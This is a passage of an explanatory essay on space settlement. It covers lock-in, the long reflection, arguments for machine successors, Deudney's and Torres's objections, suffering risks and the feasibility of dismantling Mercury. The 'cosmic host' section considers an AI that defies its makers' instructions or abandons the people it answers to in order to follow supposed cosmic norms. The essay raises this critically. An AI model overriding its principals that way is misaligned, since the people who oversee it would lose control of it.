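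A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. The commenter argued that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10 per cent of the value otherwise available, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Part of this disagreement is verbal. In its supplement, Forethought treats a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so it would count a future worth 5 per cent as survival, while the commenter would count it as a catastrophe. Both would want to prevent such a future. They still disagree about how many decisions would lose a moderate amount of value, as the world government does, and the division of space is a good reason to expect some.

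### Deciding first and launching later

If such mistakes are easy to make and settlement could make them permanent, an obvious precaution is to wait. The long reflection is a proposed period in which a civilisation that has made itself safe works out what it values before it takes irreversible steps. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord placed it between achieving safety and pursuing humanity's long-term potential. For space, it means deciding on the aims before sending the probes. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies becoming unreachable, even a long wait would put only a tiny share of them out of reach.

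MacAskill now describes his goal as "viatopia", a state of society from which people can reach a nearly best future without knowing in advance what it looks like. It would probably have very low existential risk, careful procedures for major decisions and room for many moral views. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to keep space open in the meantime. Limits on settlement might begin only once AI had begun accelerating progress explosively or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Travel beyond the solar system could require international agreement, except perhaps for missions that inspectors had verified as scientific.

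One objection is that such a pause would be unstable. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that it would take something like a world government to stop people from acting on the values they already have, and that such a government might never let the pause end. Forethought's proposals partly address his concerns, because they restrict only some activities and lapse unless governments renew them, for example every 20 years. Forethought cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, whose temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

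An expiry date makes a pause less likely to become permanent but more likely to end too soon. If a ban came up for renewal every 20 years and each renewal had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the ban would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting two centuries and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. Reflection under such a ban would therefore have to be fairly quick, which advanced AI might make possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years of thought.

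Another objection is that an impatient country or company could defect and start claiming resources while everyone else deliberates. Forethought discusses this problem mainly for agreements to slow AI, where each of two rivals may be tempted to speed up in secret. It replies that the rivals face each other repeatedly, can probably detect cheating and can respond to it. Their leaders also have their own reasons to fear explosive change. This reply applies fairly well to large industries in space, which take time to build and are hard to hide. It is much weaker for a probe to another star, because punishment would not bring the probe back. Repeated interaction also gives little protection if a single early move decides the outcome, as it might in a race for the solar system.

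### Whether reflection would produce agreement

Even a pause that held might not lead people to the same answer. *Convergence and Compromise* warns against taking comfort from how much people agree today. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful to people with very different aims. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, like walkers who set out from one spot in different directions. AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people would still start from different values and choose different ways of reflecting. Many might not want to know where reflection would lead them, just as politicians now tend to choose advisers who share their outlook.

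The essay gives reasons for doubt both if there are objective moral facts and if there are none. If there are, people may discover them, but the correct view might be so strange that few would want to act on it. If there are none, people would have less trouble acting on their considered values but little reason to arrive at the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best and which physical structures could produce them most efficiently.

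People who owned galaxies might run out of ways to spend on themselves and give the rest to good causes, but present evidence for this is weak. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or collecting galaxies for their own sake.

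Forethought replies, more hopefully, that people may not have to agree, because they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This works because the two groups want different things. If both wanted as many galaxies as possible, each to use in its own very specific way, neither could gain much from a deal. Supporters of the correct moral view, if there is one, would then get only the share they could bargain for. They might get nothing if power were held by so few people that none of them supported that view.

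A group might also threaten to create something another group finds terrible, such as mass cruelty to animals, to extract resources from it. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few of these threats could destroy most of the future's value. The essay is not based on in-depth study of the problem, and it notes that other researchers publish little about it because publicity could encourage threats.

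If people can trade, a long reflection is useful even if it ends in disagreement, because it gives them time to learn what they want before they divide things up. But waiting could also make a deal harder. According to the essay, people who are not yet rich may be satisfied with a modest share, whereas very rich people may care mostly about goals that every extra galaxy would further. Reflection might also lead more people to adopt such goals.

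MacAskill changed his estimate of F because of these arguments. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he had put the value of the future, given survival, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. He revised this to nearly 10 per cent and then, after closer analysis, to between 5 and 10 per cent. The 10 per cent in the opening calculation is therefore at the top of his range and is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

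### Machines as heirs

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known argument for welcoming machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He argues that people inherit from their ancestors through both genes and culture, and that culture has become more important. Culture has so far depended on human brains and bodies, but he expects this to end once machines can think, build and reproduce without help. He compares the change to a hypothesis about the origin of life in which clay crystals first carried heredity and organic molecules later took over. He sees the machines as children of our minds, and expects humanity to fade away as ageing parents do. He thinks little need be lost, because the machines would have the means and a reason to remember us.

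Moravec also argues that a person is a pattern of activity, not the material that carries it. He describes a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, without the patient noticing a difference. Anyone who accepts this argument has less reason to care whether the settlers have human bodies. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec imagined machine intelligence spreading through space and turning whatever it reached into computation. In this setting, minds with human needs would compete badly.

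Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-winner of the 2024 Turing Award, defends a similar view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no shared point of view or single authority that could decide how the world should go. He also argued that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. Inevitability would not make succession good, but Sutton welcomes it for a separate reason. He sees it as a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds designed by other minds. He thinks people can choose to be proud of such offspring.

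The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more directly moral argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He reasons that if artificial beings could have much better lives than ours, and existing people could make way for them with comparatively little sacrifice, the planet's resources would do more good supporting them than us. He concludes that humanity should bring about its own extinction. Hanson offers a less drastic defence, suggesting that much fear of AI is really fear that our descendants will differ from us, which biological descendants would also do, given enough time.

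Shiller's argument assumes that the successors would have lives that could go well for them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the alternative, a society of technological wonders with no conscious inhabitants, as "a Disneyland without children". The writer Daniel Faggella would give up human control only to what he calls a "worthy successor", and consciousness is one of his conditions. Nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. A machine trained on human writing could describe feelings it did not have, and *Convergence and Compromise* points out that designers could make digital minds that never complained about servitude even if it was bad. Sending unconscious machines into space by mistake could waste as much as never leaving Earth.

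Successors might also be conscious but care about nothing that people value. *Convergence and Compromise* questions the common belief that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection but AI systems would not, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead people to the same exacting goal. If something else leads them there, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, it might also influence a conscious AI. If nothing does, human settlers would eventually disagree with one another too. Though not intended as a defense of machine successors, this argument weakens the objection that they would not be human. It does not reduce the worry about an AI with a fixed and worthless goal, which would have no interest in moral reflection.

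An AI of that kind might also displace aliens who would have made better use of the space. Forethought estimates that there may be an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If those aliens would have used it well, it would be worse for worthless machines to spread from Earth than for nothing to spread at all.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers what newcomers might owe to those already there. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of older civilisations and their superintelligences, the beings running a simulation we live in, or a god. If it has norms, Bostrom argues, people have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect them and be a good cosmic citizen. He compares insisting that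 human values prevail everywhere to arrogantly disregarding the norms of the society one lives in. This would seem to imply that an AI settling space should not treat every empty galaxy as free to take, even if its makers had told it to claim them all.

But nobody knows what these norms are or whether such a host exists. A civilisation's age and power would not make its norms good either, since it could have locked in a moral mistake long ago. An AI that deferred to its best guess about the host might therefore abandon the people it answered to in order to follow norms that are bad or that no host ever set.

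## The view that expansion should be refused or held back

Bostrom and MacAskill would accept delay to make expansion safer or better. Other writers think expansion itself is the danger, and that people should refuse it or at least hold it back until they know how to make it safe. Some expect it to cause wars that humanity might not survive. Others expect it to multiply suffering, or think people have no right to remake other worlds.

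The most detailed case against expansion comes from Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues against "space expansionism", which he describes in Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* as a century-old body of thought holding that humans can and should go into space and that humanity will benefit greatly. He does not object to exploration, but he thinks it hardly needs people any more, because probes have become steadily cheaper while keeping a human alive in space costs about as much as it did 50 years ago. Milligan (2024) classes the book as "space skepticism". Bramble (2026), in *Lunacy*, due out on 20 October, also calls settlement a mistake and disputes ten common reasons for it, including the idea of Mars as a backup.

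### Missiles, asteroids and rival worlds

Deudney counts long-range nuclear missiles as space technology because they travel through space to reach their targets, which he argues is part of what makes them so effective. He concludes that the space age has so far done more harm than good, because it has made nuclear war more likely. A critic in The Space Review replies that only weapons based in space are space weapons, and that the American space programme stopped relying on these missiles after its first launchers. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, accepts that rocketry and military activity have been closely connected.

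The dispute over classification matters less than it seems, because abandoning a Mars settlement would not remove any missiles. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, suggests that Deudney includes the history to change readers' starting assumption, so that they expect danger as well as benefits from new space projects. That is reasonable, but the danger of further expansion depends on what that expansion would do.

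Deudney argues that settling space would be dangerous in six ways: it would create new occasions for war, turn some natural hazards into weapons, loosen restraints on dangerous technology, encourage totalitarian rule, produce people alien to one another, and bring hazards that nobody has foreseen. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) restates and answers each of these arguments.

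Apart from nuclear weapons, Deudney worries most about asteroids. Thorstad points out that a system for deflecting asteroids could also aim them. Deudney argues that this danger grows once people live beyond Earth, because the planet's deep gravity well makes it easy to hit from above and hard to defend. Gottlieb answers that defenders stationed around the solar system could reach more asteroids, and sooner, than defenders on Earth. Deliberate strikes might become more likely and accidental ones rarer, so the total risk could rise or fall. Gottlieb concedes that this depends largely on whether settlers would want to attack.

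Deudney thinks that to live on Mars or in an orbiting habitat, people would have to alter their bodies as well as their equipment, and that their values would change too. He thinks no single government could easily manage such scattered communities. Gottlieb replies that people will modify themselves on Earth anyway, and that distance might even help by keeping risky research away from everyone else.

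Distance could also put dangerous research beyond anyone's control. Deudney's example is superintelligence, which a settlement could build even if Earth had banned it. Gottlieb doubts this, first because settlers would know that living far from Earth would not protect them from a hostile AI. This reason is weak, since companies on Earth are trying to build superintelligence even though they would have no protection either. He argues more convincingly that superintelligence will probably arrive before large settlements or alongside them, by which time the ban would already have failed. Fenwick points out a related gap in *Dark Skies*, where Deudney says little about how advanced AI would change settlement, or about digital people. Deudney's settlers are mostly biological humans in the solar system, and he regards other stars as out of reach on any timescale worth considering.

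The threat from hostile settlements could also frighten people on Earth into accepting a totalitarian world government. Gottlieb's discussion of freedom doesn't answer this worry, because it mostly concerns life inside the settlements, where he thinks people should not expect all the liberties they have on Earth.

Deudney would permit many activities in space. According to a review in The New Atlantis, he favours a "Clarke–Sagan" programme, named after two writers on space, which would serve Earth through arms control and cooperation. *An Inflection Point for Space* (Perkovich, 2022) gives the details. Satellites would monitor the environment and other threats, and countries would explore the solar system together for knowledge. The major space powers would run asteroid defence as a joint project and agree, with verification, not to build their own systems. Deudney would strengthen the Outer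 Space Treaty of 1967. He would also scrap nuclear ballistic missiles, ban orbiting weapons designed to attack other objects in orbit, and give up large structures in orbit around Earth and all settlements on other worlds. He compares a Mars colony to "the first cancer cell that appears in a human body", which is dangerous because of what it will become.

Perkovich admires the book but thinks it neglects how far nuclear deterrence may have prevented wars between major powers. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review by a self-described opponent, argues more generally that Deudney offers little support for his prediction that his own policies would turn out better. This is the main weakness of the case, because listing the dangers of leaving does not show that they exceed the dangers of staying. Of the six mechanisms, all but attack from above could operate in some form on a crowded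 Earth with advanced technology.

### Worlds that cannot trust or police one another

The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres), who drew on Deudney's work before *Dark Skies* came out, extended the argument to interstellar expansion in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures* and an essay for Nautilus.

1. As people spread, natural selection and, much faster, deliberate modification will produce new species with different minds. Isolation will give them different cultures and political systems.
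2. Groups that differ this much will struggle to understand each other's intentions. Some may even doubt that the others are conscious, and so see no wrong in harming them.
3. Without trust, each group will read its neighbours' defences as preparation for attack and arm itself in response, even if all of them want peace. Theorists of international relations call this the security dilemma.
4. On Earth, a government with a monopoly on force can end such a spiral. Thomas Hobbes called it the Leviathan. No government could respond quickly enough to keep order between the stars.
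5. Deterrence will not replace it. With very many civilisations about, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish, and future weapons might leave it unable to retaliate.
6. A civilisation that merely fears a later attack may therefore find it rational to strike first, and nobody can prevent a catastrophic war.

Torres illustrates the fourth step with a planet about 20 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to reach Earth.

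In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher notes that Torres sometimes argues only that people could not rule out such a war and sometimes that war is likely. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but almost any large undertaking could lead to disaster. To get from the weaker claim to a policy, Torres relies on "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and concludes that for space settlement, "the longer the delay, the better". But if people stay on Earth, everyone might die there. Maximin therefore favours staying only if such a war would be worse than extinction, as it could be if it involved suffering on a vast scale.

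Danaher also thinks isolation would make conflict less likely. Hobbes's war of all against all arises when people within reach of one another compete for scarce resources, and settlements 200 light years apart would have little to compete for. In his 2019 reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković calls the Hobbesian picture largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

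Torres's argument requires settlements that are close enough to threaten each other but too far apart to share a government. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on historical empires, that a government can function if messages take no more than about three months each way and an army takes no more than about six. Mars is within both limits, even with present spacecraft. The nearest star, at 4.2 light years, is far outside them. The claim that no shared government, or Leviathan, is possible therefore holds between stars, but attacks there would also be slow, unless a weapon could spread by itself at nearly light speed. The claim does not hold within the solar system, where attacks would be much easier.

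Forrest Landry has nonetheless argued that Earth and Mars would go to war. *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* (Remmelt, 2023) presents his argument that the communication delay would make the two cultures diverge until neither could keep track of the other's weapons, and that one would then certainly strike first. A commenter pointed out that Britain and Australia once had a communication delay of months, yet Australians did not want to attack Britain. People on Mars could follow Earth's news, study on Earth and receive weapons inspectors. Landry answered that modern technology makes cultures change faster, and that small differences would grow over hundreds or thousands of years. His answer gives a reason for concern, but it falls well short of showing that a first strike would be certain.

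Torres's first step is less convincing if the settlers are machines. If probes could keep their original goals for ever, as people who worry about lock-in fear, their descendants would not drift apart as biological settlers would. The same expansion could hardly suffer fully from both lock-in and drift, though it might begin with one and end with the other.

### Suffering that grows with everything else

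Even a peaceful expansion could be bad if it contained enough misery. Tobias Baumann, who wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, is concerned with suffering risks, or s-risks, which he defines as futures with vastly more suffering than has existed so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* explains that a settled universe would contain many more conscious minds, so the total amount of suffering could be many times larger if things did not go well enough.

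*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011, revised until 2019) has the fullest list of what might go wrong. Settlers might terraform planets, making them fit for life from Earth, or send out capsules of microbes to start evolution elsewhere. Although many people would welcome this spread of life, it might cause suffering for millions of years, because most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully.

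Digital minds could suffer in greater numbers. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, including creatures that feel pain. An AI might also rely on huge numbers of small learning programs, and some of these might suffer if they resembled the pain systems in brains closely enough. Tomasik calls them "suffering subroutines". Indifference could allow this to happen even without cruelty, because the programs would be useful and could not object.

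Conflict between powerful agents would add to the harm even if it never led to open war. An AI preparing to face a rival might simulate enormous numbers of possible battles. If accuracy required it to model the participants in detail, the simulated participants might feel what happened to them. Tomasik does not expect a misaligned AI with a pointless goal to be harmless either, because it would still need science, planning and a large workforce of machines, any of which might involve minds that suffer.

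He estimates about a 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This personal estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still think expansion well worth having.

The best reply is that a peaceful, well-governed civilisation would want to reduce suffering and be able to. Gottlieb observes that much present suffering is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. People eat factory-farmed chicken for the taste, not because they want the birds to suffer. Settlers could hardly raise livestock in a space habitat, so they would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown without animals. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would change the balance. Nobody has found any such animals, environmentalists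 might want to leave them alone, and a planet's wildlife uses only a tiny part of its star's energy.

That last point is his strongest. A Dyson swarm that used the Sun's whole output for computing would have about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. Even if each unit of energy led to only a millionth as much suffering as it does on Earth now, the total would be about 2,000 times today's. A humane civilisation would need to eliminate suffering almost everywhere, not just reduce it per mind. This may be possible for minds that people design from scratch, which is a reason to settle the rules for digital minds before building them in large numbers.

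Gottlieb considers a less extreme case, taken from Marko Kovic. In it, ten billion people live on Earth about as well as people do now, two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt at terraforming, and half a million on Mars suffer from radiation damage and wasting muscles. Gottlieb argues that if the settlers' lives are worth living, this future is better on most moral theories than one without them. People who give suffering much greater weight than happiness would disagree.

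### Whether other worlds deserve protection

Some objections to expansion do not depend on anyone's welfare. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell wrote in 2004 that microbes have "intrinsic worth equal to, if not greater than, that of any other species". If he is right, finding microbes on Mars would give us a serious moral reason not to settle there, though Gottlieb notes that Cockell's later work seems to resist that conclusion. Others hold that even a lifeless world has a right to remain as it is.

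Gottlieb rejects both claims. He argues that any worth microbes have must come from something, and that it cannot come from consciousness, which they lack. He also finds it unclear how a sterile planet could hold rights. He takes the scientific case for protection more seriously. Ian Stoner has argued that people have some reason not to disturb objects of scientific value, and Gottlieb agrees that Martian microbes could justify waiting while scientists studied them. But this reason weakens as scientists learn more, and an approaching asteroid would override it.

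Gottlieb does allow that some uses of a dead world would be wrong. He says that building a giant roller coaster around Olympus Mons, the Martian volcano, would be as grotesque as filling the floor of the Grand Canyon with a shopping mall. He adds that settlement doesn't require anything of the kind, which is true of a modest base on Mars but not of a Dyson swarm built by taking Mercury apart. If a roller coaster would wrong a world or show contempt for it, using up a whole planet surely would too, so advocates of the swarm can't use Gottlieb's reply. They would have to argue that the benefits justify the loss, or agree to leave some worlds alone.

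People who want to protect other worlds can agree with Tomasik that lifeless planets should stay lifeless. They would disagree with him about a planet full of wild animals, since many environmentalists would leave it untouched and Tomasik would want to help the animals.

### Refusing for now and refusing for ever

Deudney advises humanity to "stay home" for the foreseeable future. Fenwick takes this to mean at least a few centuries, though he thinks Deudney comes close to concluding that leaving could never be safe. *an informal review of space exploration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people could forget about space for 200 years and then settle other stars much more easily with technology such as AI and self-copying robots. At the rate Ord gives, about 600 galaxies would move out of reach during that wait. Refusing forever would mean losing all 20 billion or so reachable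 galaxies, and would also leave humanity to die with Earth. Torres accepts that people must eventually leave, since the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years.

Delaying expansion makes sense only if something can improve in the meantime. The dangers Deudney describes might shrink as institutions mature. Torres's argument depends on the distance between stars, which will stay large. If that argument works at all, waiting would not make it safe to settle other stars unless people found a way to keep the peace without a common government.

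Caleb Peppiatt makes a careful case for waiting in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. He argues that people ought not to take a step now if it meets four conditions:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a real risk of catastrophe.
- Nobody can yet reliably prevent that catastrophe.
- People can postpone the step without losing comparable benefits.

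He thinks sending out self-replicating probes, seeding planets with microbes and founding independent colonies that can expand further all meet these conditions. He does not rule out settlement within the solar system, which he considers easier to govern. Deudney, by contrast, warns mostly about settlement there.

The last condition is the most doubtful. Ord's figures support it on lost galaxies, but waiting carries other risks. Humanity might die out in a disaster that a settlement elsewhere would have survived, or someone less scrupulous might expand first. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another forum post, argues that a country far behind in economic power on Earth could overtake the leader by starting a Dyson swarm, and that the swarm's owner would then control the future. A country that refused to expand on principle might therefore let a rival gain that control.

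Aliens might also take the place of settlers from Earth. Tomasik works through an example in which settlement by a random alien civilisation causes one unit of suffering and settlement under humane human values causes half a unit. Let Q be the probability that humane values lose control of an expansion from Earth, which would then be as bad as the alien one, and P the probability that aliens come if people stay home. Expansion from Earth causes less suffering only if

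$$P > Q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - Q) = \frac{1 + Q}{2}$$

If Q is 50 per cent, P must exceed 75 per cent. Even with no risk of losing control, P must exceed 50 per cent, so the even chance that Forethought suggests would not be enough. The half unit is only an illustration. If humane settlers caused a tenth of a unit, the first threshold would fall from 75 to 55 per cent. Applying the same formula to human rivals gives a very different result. Without a global ban, somebody from Earth will probably go, so P is close to 100 per cent. If the others would do twice as much harm, the more humane group should go too, unless it is almost certain to lose control.

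So the case for staying on Earth depends on a ban that binds everyone, which is a problem for Deudney. He wants to give up large structures in orbit partly because securing them would take a "highly hierarchical world state", which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Fenwick objects that keeping everyone on Earth would also take a good deal of coercion, which Deudney doesn't discuss enough. Someone convinced that settlement would end in ruin could justify almost any oppression to prevent it. Treaties, perhaps with the expiry dates that Forethought proposes, might be enough while only a few governments and companies can reach other planets. But as spaceflight got cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more people.

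Despite his pessimism, Tomasik doesn't recommend a ban. He expects someone to keep developing the technology whatever its critics do, and he expects those developers to end up with most of the world's power. He prefers a bargain in which people who fear suffering stop opposing expansion and its supporters accept safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that contain suffering. This would give up a very small chance of preventing expansion for a better chance of reducing the suffering it causes.

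## Whether machines could build a solar-system industry

Supporters and opponents of expansion mostly assume it is possible. The first large step would be an industry beyond Earth that ran on sunlight and local materials, and nothing like that exists yet. The case that machines could build one rests on calculations, the best known of which estimates that they could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm in 31 years.

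### Designs that physics allows

Exploratory engineering means reasoning about designs that known physics permits but nobody can yet build. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on it for their Mercury model, but they also require that future engineers could plausibly build the design, which they admit is much harder to check than whether physics permits it. We may know from physics that a machine would work without knowing when or how people will manage to build it.

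Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will be able to automate any task and will eventually learn to do anything that already happens in nature. By the second assumption, self-copying machines and AI must both be possible because cells copy themselves and brains think, even if engineers end up making them from reprogrammed cells. But Armstrong and Sandberg expect these technologies "over the next few millennia", and their 31-year timeline starts only once the technologies exist. Anyone who expects a swarm this century is also assuming that AI will bring the technologies about sooner.

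The method has worked before, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies AI progress, gives two examples. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early in proposing a worldwide relay of three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples to make its point, and that a list that included the failures might look far worse.

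The paper's main criticism is that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It calls for studies that specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control, and then estimate how long a given technology would take. Such a study doesn't have to model a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

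### Taking Mercury apart

In the Mercury model, thin mirrors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and focus sunlight on heat engines, which beam power back to the planet for further mining. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Armstrong and Sandberg spread half of Mercury's mass over it, which gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

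Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the panels receive 9 billion watts. A third of this becomes useful power, and a tenth of the useful power goes into throwing material off the planet. Each kilogram takes about nine million joules to lift, so the launchers can lift

$$\frac{9 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{10}}{9 \times 10^6} \approx 33\ \text{kg per second}$$

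or about 2,900 tonnes a day. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years, about 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, to turn ore into working collectors in the right orbit, and assume that half the ore is usable. The first square kilometre therefore yields

$$\frac{33 \times 1.58 \times 10^8 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{3.92} \approx 6.7 \times 10^8\ \text{m}^2 = 670\ \text{km}^2$$

of new collectors, and each of those can yield another 670 in the next five years. After five cycles the collectors cover only about 0.3 per cent of the sphere, but the sixth cycle is enough to cover the rest. That makes 30 years, close to the 31 years and 85 days that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four. The shortcut is slightly generous, because ore lifted late in a cycle would not be ready by the end of it. If every load takes its own five years, the same inputs give about 41 years.

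Errors of this size hardly matter, because growth is exponential. The job would take between 16 and 17 cycles, or about 83 years, if each cycle yielded only ten times as many collectors, and about 276 years if the number of collectors doubled every five years.

The energy budget also looks adequate. Lifting leaves 81 million joules to process each kilogram. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), a study of how fast energy production could grow, puts the energy now used to make a kilogram of steel at 13 million joules and a kilogram of aluminium at 76 million.

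Heat is a more serious problem, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention it only as a worry about cooling the planet's core. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. Most of that energy would have to pass through launchers on the planet in four years, an average of roughly 190 million watts for every square metre of ground. If just 1 per cent of it turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 2,100°C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt iron. Stretching the last stage from four years to 400 would lower that to about 490°C, not much hotter than midday on Mercury now. So 31 years is probably too short, though a few centuries would still be very fast for dismantling a planet.

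Having to import parts from Earth would delay the swarm far more. If 1 per cent of each collector, perhaps its electronics, had to come from Earth, the first cycle would need about 26,000 tonnes of these parts, the second 18 million and the third 12 billion. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes to orbit since 2023, over 80 per cent of the world's total in each year, according to Fortune (2026). Rocket deliveries would therefore soon limit the swarm's growth. Even if the imported share were one part in a million, the complete swarm would need 165 trillion tonnes from Earth. Musk told investors that Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, will probably launch 10 million tons a year eventually, as Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. At that rate, the deliveries would take over 16 million years.

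### Machines that make all their own parts

The Mercury model therefore works only if machines can make almost everything they need from local rock, including more of themselves. Nobody has built a machine or factory that can do this. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that NASA had a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon in 1980, and they expect future engineers to do better. But an unbuilt design is weak evidence that the factory would keep running, let alone keep copying itself without help.

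The same year, Robert Freitas drew on the NASA design to describe a self-copying interstellar probe in detail. The probe would use fusion power and need only basic AI. The part that copied itself would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it would gather fuel so slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg consider his assumptions so cautious that they treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit on the mass of a workable replicator.

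They do not use his copying time for Mercury. If they had started with one of his machines and doubled the number every 500 years, converting half the planet would have taken about 29,000 years. That doubling time is pessimistic for Mercury, since machines near the Sun could use sunlight and would not have to collect fusion fuel. But the comparison shows how much depends on the five-year turnaround, which is assumed and not based on any factory design. The mines, refineries and launchers would also have to multiply 670-fold in each cycle, and the model makes no separate allowance for building them.

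Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is more optimistic about timing. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he describes self-replication as a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion. He considers the Moon an ideal manufacturing base and argues that its materials would be enough to build nuclear reactors such as Magnox, an early British design. Reactors would be useful there because the lunar night lasts about two weeks. He argues that today's large language models suit the human social world but are poorly suited to the physical one, because they don't learn by sensing and acting in it. He would combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

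Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, takes the opposite view of AI in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that an AI able to do every job people do remotely would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so the hardware can do skilled work when a competent operator controls it. This is a good answer to doubts about assembly and repair, but it does not show that a small outpost could make its own computer chips, which on Earth depend on very long supply chains.

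### How fast an automated industry could double

Most estimates of the speed of automated growth are for Earth, where supply chains already exist. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates this speed in two ways. The first uses American factories, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their equipment and buildings. In principle they could therefore reproduce themselves in about two years, and AI management might cut that to a year or less. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human planning and design bring it back to about a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently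 took six years to double.

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make. It estimates how fast growth could eventually get by looking at animals such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks. Epoch AI calls comparisons of this kind weak evidence, which seems right, because flies can reproduce without building industrial facilities such as steel mills.

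Binder instead starts from the US government's record of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He supposes that robots and computers replace all the workers, and uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow. With no new technology, its output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Reinvesting only half the output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months. Growth would be slower at the start because there are few robots and automated factories today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

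An industry on the Moon or Mercury could not burn coal or oil. Binder finds that on Earth, replacing fossil fuels with electricity at today's production costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. He then asks in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* how much better solar power could get. The answer depends on energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. A panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day would have a payback time of ten days, and this would limit how fast an economy running on such panels could grow.

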